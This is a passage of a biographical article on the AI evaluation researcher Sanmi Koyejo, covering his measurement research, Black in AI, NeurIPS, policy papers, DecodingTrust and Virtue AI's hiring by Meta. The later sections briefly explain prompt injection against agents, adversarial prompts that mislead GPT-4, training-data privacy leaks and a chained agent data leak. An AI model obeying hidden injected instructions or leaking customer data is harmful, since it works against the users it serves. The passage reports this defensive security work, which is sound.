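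The savings require many questions at every difficulty level, so Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write new ones at a requested difficulty. They recommended that human experts check these questions for bias. So far, their method handles only answers scored as either right or wrong.

This research also bears on the emergence debate. Truong and colleagues assumed that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and fitted that line to 67 models. Its predictions reached an AUC of 0.82 on held-out models and questions. Much of that success probably comes from differences in question difficulty, which accounted for most of the predictive power elsewhere in the study. AIMS's *Efficiency* reports a later result by Truong, Koyejo and two colleagues, who used adaptive tests to study scaling with 50 questions per benchmark, a 99.9% reduction.

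Koyejo was one of seven advisers on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmark saturation, which occurs when a test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

### Textbooks and the error bar

Koyejo has written textbooks on both his older and newer interests. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Stanford University, 2025), written with Truong and Andreas Haupt, grew out of notes for a Stanford course he taught in autumn 2023. It covers how a program can learn a goal from people's choices instead of having an engineer write it down, which is the idea behind metric elicitation. It also covers how to combine the preferences of people who disagree and whose preferences should count.

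The newer book, *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), treats evaluation as inference. A model's answers to a benchmark are evidence about an ability, and the average score is only the start of the analysis. Later chapters deal with developers who train their models to do well on the benchmark itself. AIMS, the Stanford community around the book, wants every score reported with its uncertainty. For example, if a model scores 87% on 100 questions, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way, compared with about two for the same score on 1,000 questions.

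Koyejo wants the error bars on AI evaluations to cover more than the chance variation in which questions a test includes. He told Amrita Khalid of TIME in August 2026 that a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting "and get an answer with an error bar". He drew comparisons with clinical trials, which use biomarkers whose predictive power is known, and with auditing, whose standards have held up when tested against real failures. Medical researchers learned which biomarkers to trust by tracking patients' outcomes. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to measure how models perform in hospitals and schools and compare the results with the models' earlier scores.

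## Public offices, Virtue AI and Meta

Koyejo has helped to run Black in AI, the NeurIPS Foundation, and the Association for Health Learning and Inference (AHLI).

### Black in AI

Black in AI is a non-profit that helps people of African descent take part in AI research and policy. It grew out of the 2016 NeurIPS conference in Barcelona, where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, including herself. That was around one in a thousand attendees, whether attendance was 5,500, as Black in AI reports, or 8,500, as the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* reports.

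It is not certain whether Koyejo co-founded Black in AI. His biography on NeurIPS's *Organizers* (2022) calls him a co-founder. Black in AI names only Gebru and Rediet Abebe as founders, who set it up as a membership organisation in 2017. The MacArthur Foundation describes a small email group that included Gebru, Abebe, Devin Guillory "and others", so Koyejo may have belonged to that early group.

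Koyejo became president of Black in AI while he was still at Illinois. Khalid wrote in TIME in August 2026 that Koyejo had been president for five years, so he started in about 2021. In 2022 he told The Africa I Know that the organisation had just hired full-time leaders and staff for the first time, and that fundraising could be taxing. It had 3,800 members in more than 50 countries when the MacArthur Foundation profiled it, and Black in AI (2026) reported more than 6,500 in 119 countries in May 2026.

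Much of Black in AI's work is with students. Its mentoring programme for Black applicants to graduate school began with five people and accepted 95 in the 2019–20 academic year. The group also pressed universities to drop the GRE, an admissions exam that charges a fee and has a reputation for bias against poorer applicants, and Berkeley dropped it. In one Berkeley doctoral cohort in computer science, eight of the 13 new Black students had been through Black in AI's academic programme. Koyejo expected "huge downstream effects" from helping people at that stage.

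The Berkeley figures are encouraging, but they do not separate the effect of the mentoring from the effect of dropping the exam. They also come from the MacArthur Foundation, which funded Black in AI with $460,000 in three grants between 2018 and 2020.

Koyejo argues that this work matters because the people who build a tool affect how it turns out. He told The Africa I Know that Africans who are good at AI can build tools for problems that others have not considered. He also warned that AI tends to worsen existing social biases unless it has guardrails.

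### NeurIPS and AHLI

Six years after Gebru's count at the same conference, Koyejo and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind were the general chairs of NeurIPS 2022. They led a large volunteer team, with four programme chairs and separate chairs for workshops, tutorials, competitions, benchmarks and ethics review. Koyejo said that year's meeting would offer financial support to researchers from different backgrounds and try out a scheme for reaching pupils early in their education. He thought lasting change depended on who entered the field.

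He also sits on the board of the foundation that runs the conference. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2022* (2022) lists him, as do its board lists for 2023 through 2026.

AHLI, a smaller organisation for people who apply machine learning to medicine, holds the annual Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning. Koyejo was on its board by April 2025, when Deep Learning Indaba, which organises machine learning events in Africa, published a biography of him.

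### Advice to governments

In 2025 Koyejo co-authored "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", a *Science* article led by Rishi Bommasani. It argues that evidence should shape AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence, since companies hold much of the information that governments need. Its recommendations include encouraging companies to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Stanford University lists the authors after Bommasani alphabetically, so Koyejo's ninth place does not indicate how much he contributed.

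The same is nearly true of "Shaping AI's impact on billions of lives", published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. Koyejo is sixth of nine authors, who are listed alphabetically except for the last two. The others include Jeff Dean of Google, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and David Patterson, who shared the Turing Award with Hennessy. The group rejects both leaving AI to the market and regulating it heavily, and asks the people who build it to work deliberately for the common good. To make this concrete, it proposes 18 milestones for researchers.

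He was the last of nine authors on *Mind the (Language) Gap*, a white paper from Stanford HAI about languages with too little digital text to train a good language model. It calls for more investment, development led by the communities that speak these languages, and fair ownership of the data. Truong was also an author.

Koyejo has also briefed members of Congress, according to his Stanford University biography, which gives no dates or subjects. The biography also says that the 2024 *Economic Report of the President*, the White House's annual review of the economy, cites his work on measurement. It does not name the work, though the 2023 paper on emergent abilities would fit the description. A version of the biography for journalists says his work "influenced" the report, but a citation shows only that the White House's economists knew of the work.

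### PECASE and the TIME list

Koyejo has received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers. Deep Learning Indaba listed it among his awards in April 2025.

On 27 August 2026, TIME named Koyejo one of the 100 most influential people in AI. In the entry, Khalid presents him first as a co-founder of Virtue AI and says Koyejo aims to push companies towards systems that are more reliable and harder to misuse.

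### Google and DecodingTrust

Koyejo's first long industry position was at Google. He listed its Accra office as his affiliation on a 2020 paper, and he lived in Ghana for part of his time at the company. In 2022 he told The Africa I Know that he was at Google on leave from Illinois and would move to Stanford that September. NeurIPS listed him under both Stanford and Google Research in 2022 and 2023, then under Stanford alone from 2024.

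According to The Africa I Know, he was in the Brain team, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. This is probably why his Stanford biography describes him as a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. The biography also says that major technology companies, including Google DeepMind, have used his research on evaluation and safety in their products, but it gives no examples.

In 2023 he worked with Bo Li and Dawn Song, later his co-founders, on *DecodingTrust*, a large set of tests for language models. Boxin Wang was the first author. The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, in eight areas:

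- toxic language
- stereotypes
- resistance to deliberately altered inputs
- unfamiliar kinds of input
- misleading examples in the prompt
- privacy
- ethical judgement
- fairness

GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy of the two on standard benchmarks, but it was easier to mislead with prompts written for that purpose. The team suggested that this was because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. The team could also get the models to reveal private information from their training data and from earlier in a conversation.

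A company that looked only at the standard scores would have picked GPT-4 as the safer model, which could have been the wrong choice for a product open to hostile users. Both models are now long out of date, so the rankings are of historical interest.

*DecodingTrust* won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023, as did the emergent abilities paper, which gave Koyejo two at one conference.

### What Virtue AI sold

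Li, Song and Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which turned this kind of testing into a business. The fullest account of the company is *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), which the Chinese technology site Leiphone published in July 2026. It refers to two years of work with customers, so the company probably began in about 2024. The article is flattering and told from Li's point of view, but it is specific about the products.

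The first product was automated red teaming, in which a program attacks a customer's AI system before launch to find where it fails. The second was runtime guardrails, which monitor the system while people use it. One of these, VirtueGuard, checks text, images, video, audio and code. The company also sold governance tools, such as those for keeping records that a regulator or auditor can inspect. Its customers included Fortune 500 companies, and it tested models for leading AI laboratories. Banks and insurers were among the first to want such products because they handle sensitive data under strict rules.

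Much of the later work concerned agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email, running commands or changing files. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in a web page or message, and an agent that reads it may carry out the instruction. The same attack usually just makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can lead an agent to delete a database.

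Virtue AI's product for agents was meant to follow the whole chain of an agent's actions and to limit which tools and data the agent could reach. Checking each action separately can miss a data leak. For example, a company may allow an agent to open a customer file, write a summary and email an outside address, but if the agent emails that summary, the three actions together leak the customer's data.

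Leiphone lists the share of attacks blocked and the false alarm rate among the company's measures of success. These raise the same problem as the rare disease in Koyejo's early work. If 10 of every 10,000 requests to a system are attacks, a guardrail that stops nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests does well on both measures, but only nine of the roughly 109 requests it blocks are attacks.

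Public accounts do not specify which of the products Koyejo worked on. The clearest link to his research is the work on shorter tests that Truong began there as an intern.

### Hired by Meta, and the end of the arrangement

Meta was a customer of Virtue AI before it hired the team. According to Leiphone, Meta wanted the team's experience for its personalised agents, which would act on behalf of individual users. Other companies were interested too. Before accepting, the team discussed whether it could stay together, keep its freedom to do research and meet its obligations to existing customers.

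On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the team were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's division for advanced AI. An internal post about the hires, seen by Axios, called safe and reliable systems "foundational" for a company shipping AI products to billions of people. The terms were not public. Axios described the deal as the hiring of a team rather than a whole company, and Leiphone's text says much the same, although its headline calls the deal an acquisition.

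Koyejo's co-founders Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Meta had cut FAIR's staff heavily the previous autumn, and Khalid expected Koyejo to have "a crucial role" in shaping what it became.

Five weeks after her article, the arrangement was over. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the company. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," said Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who attributed this to clashing work styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models. This is Meta's account, and "work styles" could mean anything from office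 habits to a disagreement about safety.

It is unclear whether Koyejo was among those who left. He was one of the people Meta hired from Virtue AI, so on a plain reading the announcement includes him. But he had joined a different part of the organisation from Li and Song, under a different manager, and Meta may have treated his position separately. Neither he nor Stanford appears to have commented publicly.

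### Roles that sources from 2026 confirm

Koyejo kept his Stanford post when Meta hired him. In August, Khalid still described him as director of STAIR, and NeurIPS listed him under Stanford. In September, Stanford's RegLab, which works on the use of AI and data in government, still listed him as an assistant professor and one of its faculty affiliates. RegLab's biography leaves out PECASE, so its wording may predate that award, and the table uses other sources where they exist. All of these sources predate Meta's announcement in October.

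| Role | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|
| Assistant professor of computer science, Stanford | July 2026, his homepage |
| Director of STAIR | 27 August 2026, Khalid |
| Adjunct post at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | July 2026, his homepage |
| President and board chair, Black in AI | July 2026, Black in AI; as president, 27 August 2026, Khalid |
| Board member, NeurIPS Foundation | August 2026, NeurIPS |
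| Board member, AHLI | March 2026, his biography at Stanford University |
| Faculty affiliate, RegLab | September 2026, RegLab |
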